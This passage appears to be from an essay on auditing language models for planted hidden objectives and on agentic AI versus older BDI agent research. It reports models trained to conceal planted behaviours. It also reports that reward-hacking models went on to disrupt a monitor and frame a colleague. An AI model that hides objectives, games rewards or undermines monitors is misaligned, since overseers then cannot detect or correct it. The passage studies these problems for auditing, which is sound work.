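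### Why a planted objective is only a partial test

Planting objectives in language models is like planting faults in a program for mutation testing. In both cases, the result depends on whether the planted objectives or faults resemble those that arise naturally. This hardly matters for file order in the courier's Jason program, because the same swap exposes the corridor plan's first position whether the programmer put it there on purpose or by accident. In a language model, however, the traces a preference leaves seem to depend on how the model acquired it.

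Sheshadri and colleagues think that planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow training changes a small and readable part of the network, while an unplanned preference could be spread more widely. But planted behaviours could also be harder to find, because the team trained its models to hide them, and a preference that arose by accident, like the courier's, may have had no such training.

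*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) gives an example of a less deliberate fault. It finds that models that learned reward hacking also behaved worse than other models on most of a set of tests for broader misconduct, such as disrupting a monitor or framing a colleague, so training on one fault had produced others. An auditor can describe such a pattern, but she has no list of the model's actual faults to check her description against, and if she finds nothing, she can't tell whether there was anything to find. Even the models in *AuditBench* had quirks before others were planted, and the investigator might report these and get no credit.

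### Is agentic AI a repeat of earlier research?

Companies now sell many of these systems as "agentic AI". Botti (2025) argues in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* that the phrase is often a new label for something researchers defined decades ago. By 1995, Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings had described agents that act without supervision, respond to change, take the initiative and deal with other agents. Standards for communication between agents followed from 1996. Botti treats a language model as one more component that can sit between what an agent perceives and what it does. He worries that people who ignore the earlier work will spend years rediscovering it.

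Explicit BDI structures work well when somebody understands the task in advance and can write plans for it, but they don't scale to open-ended requests. Léveillé's generator needed thousands of plans for one small game, and nobody could write a plan library for a request like "help with whatever the ward needs today". Nowaczyk, who wants to keep the BDI discipline, grants that models trained on huge amounts of varied data are far more flexible than hand-built reasoning, but says they make each step less certain.

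The reply is right about plan libraries, but it applies less well to the rest of the design. Recording which goal an agent has adopted, who approved it and when the agent may drop it takes little effort, however open-ended the task is. An adoption filter and an audit both need these records. Agiollo and Omicini criticise the habit of discarding such notions once a learned model seems to work without them, though they concede that this may do no harm in simple systems with few agents.

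Botti's case is weaker where it suggests that old solutions will carry over with the old vocabulary. Agiollo and Omicini could fit many language-model agents into the BDI scheme by treating a file of notes as beliefs, even when the designers never used the word. But proofs that rely on context conditions don't apply to these agents, because a context condition can stop a plan from running and a file of notes can't. If a nurse asked the original courier to fetch a wheelchair, it would report that it had no relevant plan, whereas a language model would probably write one that somebody would then have to check.
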